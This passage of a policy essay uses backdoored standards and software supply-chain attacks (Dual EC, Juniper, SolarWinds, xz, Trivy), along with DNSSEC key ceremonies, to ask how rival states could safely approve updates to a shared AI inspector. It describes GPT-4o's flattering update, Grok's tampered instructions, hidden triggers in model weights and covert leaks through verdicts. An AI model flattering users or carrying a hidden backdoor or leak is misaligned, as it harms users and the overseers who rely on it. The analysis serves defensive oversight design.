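NIST could easily have removed the danger. If the generator had dropped half its output bits instead of 16, the holder of *d* would have had 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, which is too many to search, and the bias would also have disappeared. NIST could also have generated a new *Q* in public.

It did neither, because it deferred to the NSA. The fullest explanation is in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology for which seven outside experts each wrote a report. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found that NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked his passage on Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys".

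Ignoring the NSA would also have had drawbacks. Felten credits the agency with strengthening the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s by changing the cipher's internal tables. But the agency also pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM wanted, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. NIST needed enough expertise of its own to judge which NSA advice was helpful and which was harmful.

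When Ferguson reported the trapdoor, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing government devices needed them. The agency thought other users could reasonably generate their own points. NIST's standard explained how to do this but advised against it, and NIST would certify only products that used the NSA's points. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had expected nobody else to want such a slow and ugly generator, and that anyone could have used other points. NIST's certification rule undercuts his second argument. As far as Bernstein and colleagues know, the NSA has never publicly commented on that rule.

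A NIST staff member told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. NIST could answer the first question by trusting a colleague, whereas the second required only the mathematics that Ferguson had already supplied.

Felten also blames the way committees often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that seems harmless to the rest. Some companies had begun building products to the ANSI draft before NIST finished its own version, and this became another argument against changes.

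Critics stopped watching Dual EC while it was still in use. By the end of 2007, most cryptographers outside government considered it dead, and Brown later wrote that he had expected the publicity to make ANSI and NIST withdraw the default points. But Dual EC was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library, and by NIST's count more than 50 certified products included it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. Certification did not show that anyone had examined the generator closely, since NIST had certified a version of the OpenSSL library in which Dual EC failed its self-test whenever anyone switched it on.

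### An update that repaired the trapdoor

In the 2006 version, a program could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. This often blocked the attack, because an attacker who had seen only one block of output could not use it to compute the next state.

In March 2007 NIST revised the standard so that the generator advanced its state once more at the end of every request. The holder of *d* could calculate this new state from the output and then needed only to guess the extra input, which is sometimes easy. The official purpose was to prevent anyone who stole the current state from recovering the number just issued. That protection is useful, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have provided it without helping the holder of *d*. They don't show that anyone intended to give that help. Someone who checked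 only whether the update achieved its stated purpose would have approved it.

### What the leak added

The documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 provided evidence of the NSA's intent but no new mathematics. In them, the agency described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Five days after the first articles, NIST reopened the standard for comment, and later that month it advised against using Dual EC.

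Some of the usual account is still inference:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever knows *d* can predict the output | The mathematics, and attacks on real software with substituted points | Proved |
| The NSA supplied the design and the points | Kelsey's statements and NIST's emails | Documented |
| The NSA knew of the possible trapdoor before NIST approved the standard | Its reply to Ferguson's report, as Kelsey recounts it | Documented |
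| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Leaked documents | Documented |
| The NSA kept *d* | The programme, the refusal to generate *Q* openly and the reported payment to RSA | Inferred, though Felten calls a trapdoor "highly likely" |
| The NSA used *d* to read messages | No published example | Unknown |
| NIST knowingly approved a trapdoor | Felten found that it had acted in good faith | Unsupported |

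### Changing the locks at Juniper

A trapdoor of this kind serves whoever controls the constant *Q*, and that control can pass to someone else. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen routers. Companies and government agencies used these routers for encrypted links between sites. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) traced one of the flaws to a change in one of Dual EC's points. A later version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), explains that the intruder had only needed to replace a few constants, including Juniper's *Q*.

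Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with its own *Q*, so the NSA's *d* would not have worked. The software was also supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have defeated the attack, but a programming error kept it from running. The same release lengthened the random values that the routers sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs about 26 bytes, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from going above 20. They confirmed the weakness by installing their own *Q* on a router and decrypting its traffic.

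Nobody has shown that anyone held the secret number for Juniper's original *Q*. If someone did, an intruder took over a trapdoor already in use; otherwise, the intruder activated an idle one. *Juniper* (2015), a blog post, compares the episode to a burglar changing the locks on a backdoor after they had already been changed once.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* reports that, according to former employees, the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. Some of Juniper's engineers were worried, but the company added Dual EC to satisfy a large customer. Two people involved in Juniper's investigation, and an internal document, attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If they are right, Juniper took about three years to find the change.

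### Repairs at NIST and a refusal at ISO

The visiting committee concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to "reject it when warranted". Felten also criticised a 1989 agreement between the two agencies. It let either agency refer a disputed standard to cabinet secretaries, or even the president, and NIST could not act until they had settled the dispute. He thought that if officials read this as giving the NSA a veto, it was inappropriate and perhaps unlawful. The agencies had dropped the clause in 2010.

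NIST finished its new rules, NISTIR 7977, in March 2016. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) singles out two changes. NIST would accept contributions to a proposed standard only in writing, and it would name the NSA, or any other agency, as the designer of anything that agency had helped design. NIST also hired more cryptographers, going from four when it approved Dual EC to more than three times as many by 2019. Ronald Rivest, another of the seven reviewers, had wanted NIST to go further and put all communication with the NSA about standards in writing and on the public record.

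These reforms make a proposal easier to trace and judge. But they don't oblige NIST to act on a warning, so they still depend on its staff being willing to refuse.

ISO's members were soon willing to refuse NSA designs. The NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, in 2013, and the United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. The NSA attested that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them. After three and a half years of argument, ISO's members rejected both in April 2018. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had backdoors. A reader's comment under his post quotes a report that NSA officials had refused to provide the usual technical information. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, told Tech Monitor that Simon and Speck were good ciphers with solid security.

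In 2005 ISO accepted the American text without asking where the points came from. In 2018 its members rejected two ciphers without waiting for proof of a flaw. Those ciphers may well have been sound, but buyers had others to choose from, so if rejecting them was a mistake, it did little harm. Rejecting a sound repair to a shared inspector would do more harm, because the parties would be left with a version they knew to be faulty.

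### Why trust came back

Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST had largely recovered its standing within a few years. When it asked for encryption methods that could resist a quantum computer, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. They credit its reforms, its good record since the late 1990s and the view among many cryptographers that NIST was a victim in the Dual EC case. They also cite the lack of a credible replacement. The ANSI and ISO processes leave little room for academics, and a European research project that had run similar competitions was never meant to replace NIST.

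The cryptographers' return is therefore mixed evidence that they trusted NIST. Some believed that NIST had changed, and others may have taken part because there would be a standard with or without them. Certificate authorities have much the same reason to keep working with Chrome. A maintainer with no rival can survive a serious scandal, so the threat of exposure is less likely to deter it.

### The post-quantum dispute of 2025 and 2026

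The argument about the NSA has since moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose working groups write the internet's protocols and decide by "rough consensus" instead of a vote. One group maintains TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In April 2025 the group's chairs declared a consensus to adopt a draft that lets TLS connections set up keys using only ML-KEM, a post-quantum method that NIST has standardised. Most of the objectors want a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both.

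Daniel Bernstein, a co-author of the history of Dual EC, has led the opposition. He complained to the IETF's steering group in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026) and to its architecture board in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), which includes a section on the NSA's influence. In a message to the working group, Bernstein argued that dropping the older method takes a needless risk, since keeping it adds almost no burden. He listed 22 people who had objected in the chairs' final consultation in February 2026. Andrew Lee, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), put the count at 22 against publication and 21 in favor. He complained that the chairs had never published this count and had called another round, due to close on 8 July, in which an NSA employee new to the mailing list supported the draft.

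Supporters reply that the document is modest. Viktor Dukhovni (2026) pointed out in the same discussion that it would be informational, carry a "not recommended" label, and only specify how to use ML-KEM alone for those who choose to. Rich Salz (2026) argued that the IETF's job is to explain how to do things, not to allow only the best option, and that message size and ease of deployment matter too. He also rejected a claim that using ML-KEM alone could leak a computer's random numbers. Another participant, whom Dukhovni quotes, wrote that "not trusting the NSA and friends is not a technical argument". The steering group's appointed reviewer agreed with the chairs about the 2025 consensus. Peter Gutmann (2026), who thinks the IETF does vote in practice, accused both sides of trying to stack the result.

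The case against ML-KEM is much weaker than the case against Dual EC was in 2005, when Ferguson could point to a constant of unexplained origin and show exactly how someone might abuse it. But the "not recommended" label is less reassuring than its defenders suggest, since Dual EC was also optional and spread because large customers asked for it.

People who disagree about whether the NSA is honest can both accept the hybrid as safer. Suppose ML-KEM has a 3 per cent chance of a hidden weakness and the older method has a 30 per cent chance of being broken by a quantum computer while the message still matters. The hybrid fails only if both methods fail. If these risks are independent, the chance of that is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for ML-KEM alone.

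### Approvers who rely on one member

The public process worked well at finding the flaw. People without access to secret material found it before NIST approved the standard, and anyone could read a full description from July 2006, when Certicom's patent application became public. But the people who understood the danger could not block the standard, and the people with that power took the NSA's word. Requiring several approvals would not have helped by itself, since ANSI, ISO and NIST all relied on the NSA's expertise when they approved Dual EC.

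States approving an update to a shared inspector would be in NIST's position if only one of them, or one laboratory, could judge the retraining. Each state would need at least a few specialists who answered only to it. The states would also need a rule for handling warnings, such as suspending an update whenever someone demonstrates a way to abuse it, until the maintainer makes that abuse impossible. Ferguson's report would have met that test, but a cheating party could not block a repair merely by voicing distrust of the maintainer.

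This rule would be harder to apply to an AI model than to a random number generator. NIST should have asked whether Dual EC could contain a trapdoor. But nobody can yet rule out a hidden trigger in a model's weights, so approvers who asked the same question about a model would have to reject every one. They could still make a trapdoor less useful by pairing the new model with one a rival built, much as a hybrid pairs two kinds of encryption. They could also take some choices away from the maintainer. Felten suggested that NIST could have picked new values for *P* and *Q* at random in a public ceremony. The parties could pick the random numbers that start a training run the same way, but someone would still have to choose the training examples.

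## Are harmful updates from trusted maintainers caught in time?

NIST published the design of Dual EC, so outsiders could find the weakness by reading it. Most software updates are harder to examine because the customer gets a compiled file. The customer's computer usually checks little except the maintainer's signature before installing it. A valid signature shows that the file was signed with the maintainer's key, not that it is harmless. Checking the signature stops strangers from sending out updates in the maintainer's name, but it doesn't help if someone alters the file before the maintainer signs it, or if the maintainer is the attacker.

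The parties to a shared inspector would then depend on somebody noticing the harm, and several cases since 2020 give an idea of how long that takes. Most involve ordinary products whose thousands or millions of users could switch to something else. But the cases also include a vulnerability scanner and an antivirus program, which resemble an inspector because they read private files and report what they find.

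### A signed backdoor at SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company in September 2019, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The intruders first inserted test code into Orion, then began adding a backdoor in February 2020.

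The intruders planted a tool in the system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program. The tool inserted the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the result as usual, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one infected component to 24 March 2020. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' new chief executive told the US Senate that the intruders had designed the tool to avoid arousing the suspicion of the company's build teams, and that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

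The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic and checked for security software. SolarWinds estimated in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an infected version, according to a securities filing quoted in *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020). The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reported that the company later concluded the attackers had used the backdoor against fewer than 100 of them. An investigator who examined a random 100 of the 18,000 and missed nothing would therefore have had at most a 43 per cent chance of finding a break-in.

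The US Justice Department came close to discovering the attack. In late May 2020 it noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system. It called in Microsoft and Mandiant, a security firm then owned by FireEye, and investigators asked SolarWinds for help. SolarWinds' engineers found no vulnerability in their code, and the department bought Orion in August, according to a Wired report quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). The engineers may have been searching source code that the intruders' tool had left clean.

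FireEye detected an intrusion into its own network in November and traced it to Orion. It published its findings on 13 December, 264 days after SolarWinds signed the component. FireEye's business was finding intruders, yet it had missed the cause in the spring.

SolarWinds has since promised to build its software on several separate systems and compare the results, which is the idea behind the reproducible builds described earlier. If several states had signed Orion's finished file without building it themselves, they would have signed the backdoor too.

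### How a newcomer took over xz

The people who attacked xz got in by contributing to the project in the usual way. xz is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. In 2021 its maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin. On 29 October that year, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code records.

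From April 2022, posters using two other names complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over to someone else. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints probably came from fake accounts, since many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else. By 30 December 2022, 14 months after first contributing, Jia Tan could add code directly. The Intercept (2024) points out that a co-maintainer did not need anyone's approval.

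Jia Tan published their first release of xz in March 2023 and arranged to receive reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. In February 2024, more than two years after their first harmless change, they released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

Reviewers missed it partly because the attacker had put most of the harmful code among test files, which contain data that people can't read and seldom try to. The code that activated it was in the package sent to Linux distributors but not in the public source code, where reviewers normally look. Honest developers also add files when preparing a package, so the extra one didn't stand out.

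Distributors' testing tools began reporting errors in early March, but Jia Tan, who was responsible for handling those reports, gave a false explanation and then announced a new version in which the backdoor no longer caused the errors. The maintainer of a shared inspector would probably also be the first to hear about odd verdicts, so the parties should send such reports to one another at the same time as they send them to the maintainer.

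On 29 March, 34 days after the first infected release, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) made the backdoor public. Andres Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, had noticed that remote logins to a test system were using too much processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Most distributions had not yet put the infected versions into their standard releases, so he caught the backdoor in time, but he might well have missed it if it had not slowed logins by half a second.

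The signing key gave no protection. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, concluded that the attacker clearly had access to it.

Having a second reviewer did not protect xz. The project still had Collin, who knew the code better than anyone, when it accepted a change on 28 February 2024 with a tiny typo that switched off one of xz's security features. Collin is listed as the person who accepted it. According to the timeline, he probably overlooked the typo, although the attacker could have forged his name.

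### A scanner that stole passwords

In March 2026, attackers took over the release channel of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes Trivy as widely used. Developers run it automatically on their software to find known vulnerabilities, often in an environment that also holds the passwords and access keys they use to publish their own work.

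Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers stole an access token from Trivy's automated release system in late February. The Trivy team discovered the break-in, disclosed it on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the credentials they still had to publish an infected version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that many developers use to run Trivy.

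Those labels had let users stay on an old version they trusted. After the change, the same labels fetched different code, and the attackers had copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto it. Anyone who had specified the code's fingerprint instead of its label would have been safe. Parties that want to freeze an inspector should also specify its fingerprint, because somebody can reassign a version number to different code.

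Checking signatures would also have helped here. GitHub, which hosts the code, had signed the original changes, but the forgeries were unsigned. Anyone who checked could have seen this, but automated systems that fetched code by its label had no reason to check.

The infected add-on stole credentials before running the real scan, so users got the results they expected. An inspector could similarly give correct verdicts while copying what it read, and approvers who tested only the verdicts would not discover the copying.

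The Trivy team found the attack and began removing the bad files after about three hours, though some copies of the add-on stayed available for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers returned and published two more infected versions. Robert (2026) credits outside researchers at the security firms Socket and StepSecurity with documenting these versions. Another group of researchers found that someone had also compromised the release channel of a second scanner, KICS.

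Aqua's paid product was not affected. Aqua builds it on separate systems and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

### An antivirus company under a rival's laws

A government that can give a maintainer orders may not need to break into its systems. In June 2024 the United States banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to Americans, partly for this reason. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) notes that Russian law requires the company to help the FSB, Russia's security service, and that Kaspersky did not dispute this. The department reasoned that Russia could use its power over the company to install malware through updates to the antivirus program or its list of known threats.

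Antivirus software can access everything on a computer, and its maker can change daily what it searches for. A list meant to recognise viruses could also be made to recognise secret documents. People had the same worry about Apple's list of illegal images. When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, it said the risk did not depend on how well the software detected malware. The ban also covered updates from 29 September 2024, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

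Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision rested on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" rather than a full evaluation of its products. It had offered to let a trusted third party verify the products. Under its plan in *A shield of trust*, an independent organisation would review its code and threat-list updates in real time and report to a local regulator. The Register's *Kaspersky says Uncle Sam snubbed proposal to open up its code* (2024) reports the company's complaint that the US government had snubbed the proposal.

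The department found the company's proposals insufficient. Changing its American staff and operations, for example, would still leave employees in Russia with access to the underlying systems. The department gave its detailed response in an appendix, which it kept confidential because of the business information in it, so outsiders can't fully judge that response.

Kaspersky is right that the concern was theoretical, in that the department's argument was about what Russia could make the company do. But waiting for a harmful update would be a poor rule, since the one at SolarWinds took almost nine months to be discovered. The outside reviewer would also have had a hard job, because threats change quickly and an antivirus company can't hold back each new list of threats for weeks while somebody studies it.

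If a great power won't accept a rival's antivirus software even with an outside reviewer, it may also refuse to let a rival maintain a shared inspector. The comparison isn't exact, because Americans could buy other antivirus programs, while a state that rejected the inspector might lose the whole agreement. Choosing a maintainer from a friendly country would not remove the danger. SolarWinds was American, and Russian intelligence still used its updates to break into American government agencies.

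### Updates to AI models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Nobody had attacked the company or intended these effects. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Training scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

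The combined model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the company decided to trust the users and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

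OpenAI's written rules for the model already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on it. So the model's behaviour moved away from a rule whose wording had not changed. The parties to a shared inspector would fear the same from retraining. Their approvers should at least test the finished model, since testing each change separately would have missed this shift.

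It is harder to say what approvers should do when they only sense that something is wrong. Unlike Ferguson with Dual EC, OpenAI's testers had no flaw to demonstrate. OpenAI now says it will block a launch on such impressions even when the metrics look good. Rival states could not safely copy this rule, because a cheating party could use it to block repairs. They could instead let a vague doubt trigger a fixed period of extra testing, after which the objector would have to produce examples.

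A few weeks later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions, including one about business software, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat published in full, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

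xAI promised checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of the instructions. Publication lets outsiders study the text, but they have to trust that Grok is running the same text. A shared inspector could prove this with an attestation.

Users noticed both changes quickly because the results appeared in so many conversations. Audits can miss a hidden loyalty that affects only a narrow set of cases. Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for auditing models underdeveloped and accept that we may never be able to be certain of a model's integrity.

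### Would several approvers have stopped them?

Kaspersky is missing from this table because its case did not turn on a known harmful update.

| Case | Who made the change | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Would approval by several parties have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Russian intelligence, inside the company's systems | About eight months, and almost nine until publication | FireEye, a victim | Only if the approvers had built the program themselves |
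| xz | A trusted co-maintainer | About five weeks | Freund, by chance | Perhaps, if they had compared the package with the public source code |
| Trivy | Attackers with stolen credentials | About three hours | The Trivy team | Probably, if the approvers kept their keys outside the release system |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, by mistake | Two or three days | Users and OpenAI | Only if they had run their own tests, or one doubter could have delayed it |
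| Grok | Someone xAI has not named | About a day | Users | Yes, if Grok could not run unapproved instructions |

Requiring approval from several parties would have worked best against the changes to Trivy and Grok, which bypassed the normal process. The machine itself has to reject any update without the required signatures, because at xAI someone got around a written policy. In the other three cases, the update went through the normal process, and extra signatures would have helped only if the signers had looked for something the maintainer had not.

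Harmful updates to a shared inspector may take longer to discover than some of these did, because it would have far fewer users. If each affected user has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a harmful update, the chance that at least one of 100 will notice is 63 per cent. With four users it is 4 per cent. States would look much harder than ordinary customers do, and if each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice is 76 per cent. But they would have to keep looking, since Juniper took about three years to find the altered constant in its router software.

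Waiting before installing an update is an easy precaution, but it doesn't always help. A customer that always waited 30 days would have avoided the first infected version of Trivy. It would still have installed the first infected version of xz four days before Freund's warning, and the SolarWinds backdoor many months before FireEye's warning. Waiting also works only because others install the update first. The parties to a shared inspector would probably all change versions together, so they would need to use the delay for a trial run on real records, as described earlier.

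Some harm from a bad update is permanent, even if someone catches the update quickly. Aqua withdrew the infected version of Trivy within hours, but it had to tell users to treat every password and key the scanner could access as stolen. If a bad update to a shared inspector produced false verdicts, the parties could correct those verdicts by rerunning the old version on the stored records, but they could not recover secrets that the update had passed to a rival.

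The best protection against this is to limit each of the inspector's reports to a single yes or no. With one report a day, an update that the parties caught within three hours could leak at most one bit through these reports. If the update went unnoticed for as long as the SolarWinds backdoor, it could leak 264 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

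## Does splitting a key split the decision? The internet's root key and the end of US oversight

A shared inspector's signing key would be harder to steal or misuse if several independent people had to be present each time someone used it. The internet has handled the key at the top of its domain name system this way since 2010. The arrangement seems to have kept the key safe, but the people who attend have almost no say over what the system contains.

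### One key at the top

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or a company, looks up these addresses. To find example.org, it queries the root, which lists the servers for each top-level domain such as .org or .jp, and then queries the .org servers.

Someone who forged one of these answers could send people to a false site. Security extensions called DNSSEC guard against this with digital signatures. The root holds a fingerprint of .org's key, and .org holds a fingerprint of example.org's key, so a resolver that already has the root's key can check the whole chain. Mueller compares the holder of a key like the root's to a sovereign, because no higher authority vouches for the holder, who can undermine the security of everyone below. DNSSEC has only this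 one root, while browsers accept roots from many certificate authorities.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in Los Angeles, manages the root. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does the daily work under an older name, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). PTI operates the master key, which signs only the root's list of keys. Verisign, an American company, holds a second key, which it replaces every three months and uses to sign the root's contents. Resolvers accept Verisign's signatures because its current key is on the list signed by the master key.

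### Inside a key ceremony

PTI uses the master key only at scheduled ceremonies in guarded facilities. There are two such facilities, according to Digital Matters' *The Root KSK Rollover Is Done* (2026). Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) shows a ceremony at the one in El Segundo, California. The key is inside a tamper-resistant device that does the signing itself. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the key to leave the device only in encrypted form, and only for backup or to supply another site. If staff lose track of a package carrying a new key between sites, they must treat that key as stolen and never use it.

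A ceremony to sign Verisign's next keys goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that hold the device and the cards that switch it on.
3. At least three "crypto officers", volunteers from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, unlock deposit boxes with physical keys they have brought and take out the cards.
4. They insert the cards one at a time. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy prints, so the protection comes from the locks and the people.
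5. The staff confirm that the new keys really come from Verisign, and the device signs them.
6. The staff switch the device off and seal it in a numbered bag that would show tampering.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) gives the exact numbers:

| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
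| Open the safes | One of two controllers for the first safe and one of two for the second |
| Switch on the device | Three of seven crypto officers |
| Rebuild the key that protects backups from the older devices | Five of seven recovery key share holders, who are also outsiders |
| Rebuild the equivalent key for the newer devices | Five of seven recovery key share holders or crypto officers |

Using the master key therefore takes at least seven people in four roles. Cameras record everyone who enters, and *DNSSEC Information*, a page on IANA's site, offers the scripts, audit logs and photographs to anyone. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the master key in which auditors found no exceptions.

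The practice statement puts the chance of finding a group able to collude at less than one in a million, if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. That figure holds only if each person is dishonest independently of the others. Only the crypto officers and share holders have to be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign. If one manager could direct the other four people needed, the plot would require only three corrupt officers out of seven. At the same 5 per cent rate, the chance of that is about 1 in 270. IANA's own security staff also maintain the list of officers.

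### What the officers don't decide

The ceremony makes it hard to use the master key secretly. Someone who did so could certify a false Verisign key, use it to sign a false copy of the root, and show that copy only to chosen victims. The crypto officers are there to make sure the device signs only what the script specifies. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, another IANA document, they watch the ceremony, comment on it and report to the internet community.

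They have no part in an ordinary change to the root, such as .jp moving to new servers:

| Task | Who does it | Influence over the root's contents |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the change | The manager of the top-level domain | Can ask for changes to its own entry |
| Check the request | PTI | Can accept or reject it |
| Write the new root file and sign it | Verisign | Produces the file that resolvers believe |
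| Publish the file | Twelve organisations that run the root servers | None, since they only pass it on |
| Certify Verisign's key | PTI, with the crypto officers present | None over any single entry |

Suppose PTI wrongly accepted a request that handed a country's domain to an impostor. Verisign would add the change to the root and sign it with a key that the officers had helped to certify weeks earlier, so the signature would be valid. The officers would not see the change beforehand or at the next ceremony, because the master key signs only the list of keys. PTI and Verisign can make some changes within 48 hours, such as removing the fingerprint of a domain's key from the root when the domain's own signatures break and its manager requests the removal.

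In theory the officers could protest by staying away from key ceremonies, but at least five of the seven would have to do so, and they could not block only one bad entry. The master key's signatures last at most 21 days each, and PTI normally makes them no more than 180 days ahead. Once the signatures ran out, resolvers that check them would reject answers about every domain, including the one the officers wanted to protect. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also covers ceremonies for which the officers are unavailable, so ICANN could proceed without them.

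Like the root keys in The Update Framework, the master key certifies who holds the other keys. If states shared only a key like this, they would control who could sign updates to the inspector, but the maintainer could then sign any update it liked. To control the updates themselves, the states would have to test each one and then sign its fingerprint.

### When the US government gave up its veto

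When the root was first signed in 2010, ICANN managed the master key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010) set the rules to meet the department's "specific requirements". The department also had to approve each change to the root before Verisign made it. Mueller counts DNSSEC among the systems that private bodies built in place of states, but the US government oversaw this one for its first six years.

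The department's contract with ICANN and its approval step both ended on 1 October 2016. PTI now does the work under a contract from ICANN. The organisations that run top-level domains monitor its service, and the wider internet community reviews it from time to time. A review can start a process for moving the work to another operator. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a plan for handing the master key's operation to a successor. Verisign kept its part of the work, now under a contract with ICANN instead of the US government.

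This arguably dispersed power. No single government can now veto a change to another country's entry. Nobody who helps control the master key may also help control Verisign's key, so an insider at one can't easily misuse both. The root is public, so a country can see if someone has altered its entry, and object. If PTI does the work badly, its customers have a formal way to seek a replacement, whereas the states the IAEA inspects have no other inspectorate to turn to.

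One can also argue that the power settled in ICANN. PTI uses ICANN's buildings, property and staff, and both PTI and Verisign work under contracts from ICANN. A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives writes the rules for the master key. It decides which amendments are important enough to need public notice, and in an emergency it can make a change that takes effect on publication. The crypto officers have no vote on amendments, even those that change how many officers must attend. Davidad's "quorum to change the quorum" was meant to close this gap.

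The second argument seems stronger where it concerns decisions. Before 2016, every change needed the consent of a body that ICANN didn't control. Afterwards more people could watch and complain, but a change could take effect without approval from any of them. This happened without anyone seizing the department's power. When the department left, the decisions it used to share stayed with the organisation already doing the work, much as Grossman and Hart's residual rights stay with whoever owns the press.

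Other governments may still prefer ICANN to an American veto, because ICANN has no foreign policy of its own. But ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all in the United States, so American courts can give them orders.

### Two key changes in sixteen years

Replacing the master key means updating resolvers all over the world, whose operators ICANN mostly doesn't know. It has happened twice.

ICANN and Verisign planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. A few months beforehand, some resolvers began automatically reporting to them which keys they trusted. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe these signals as noisy. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) says more simply that many operators hadn't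 updated their systems. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact resolver operators and the developers of outdated software.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. ICANN said it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change might have caused. APNIC Labs (2018), a research group taking its own measurements, thought this claim should be checked against more data.

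The delay did little harm because the old key was still secure. Postponing a repair to an inspector that somebody has learned to evade would do much more harm.

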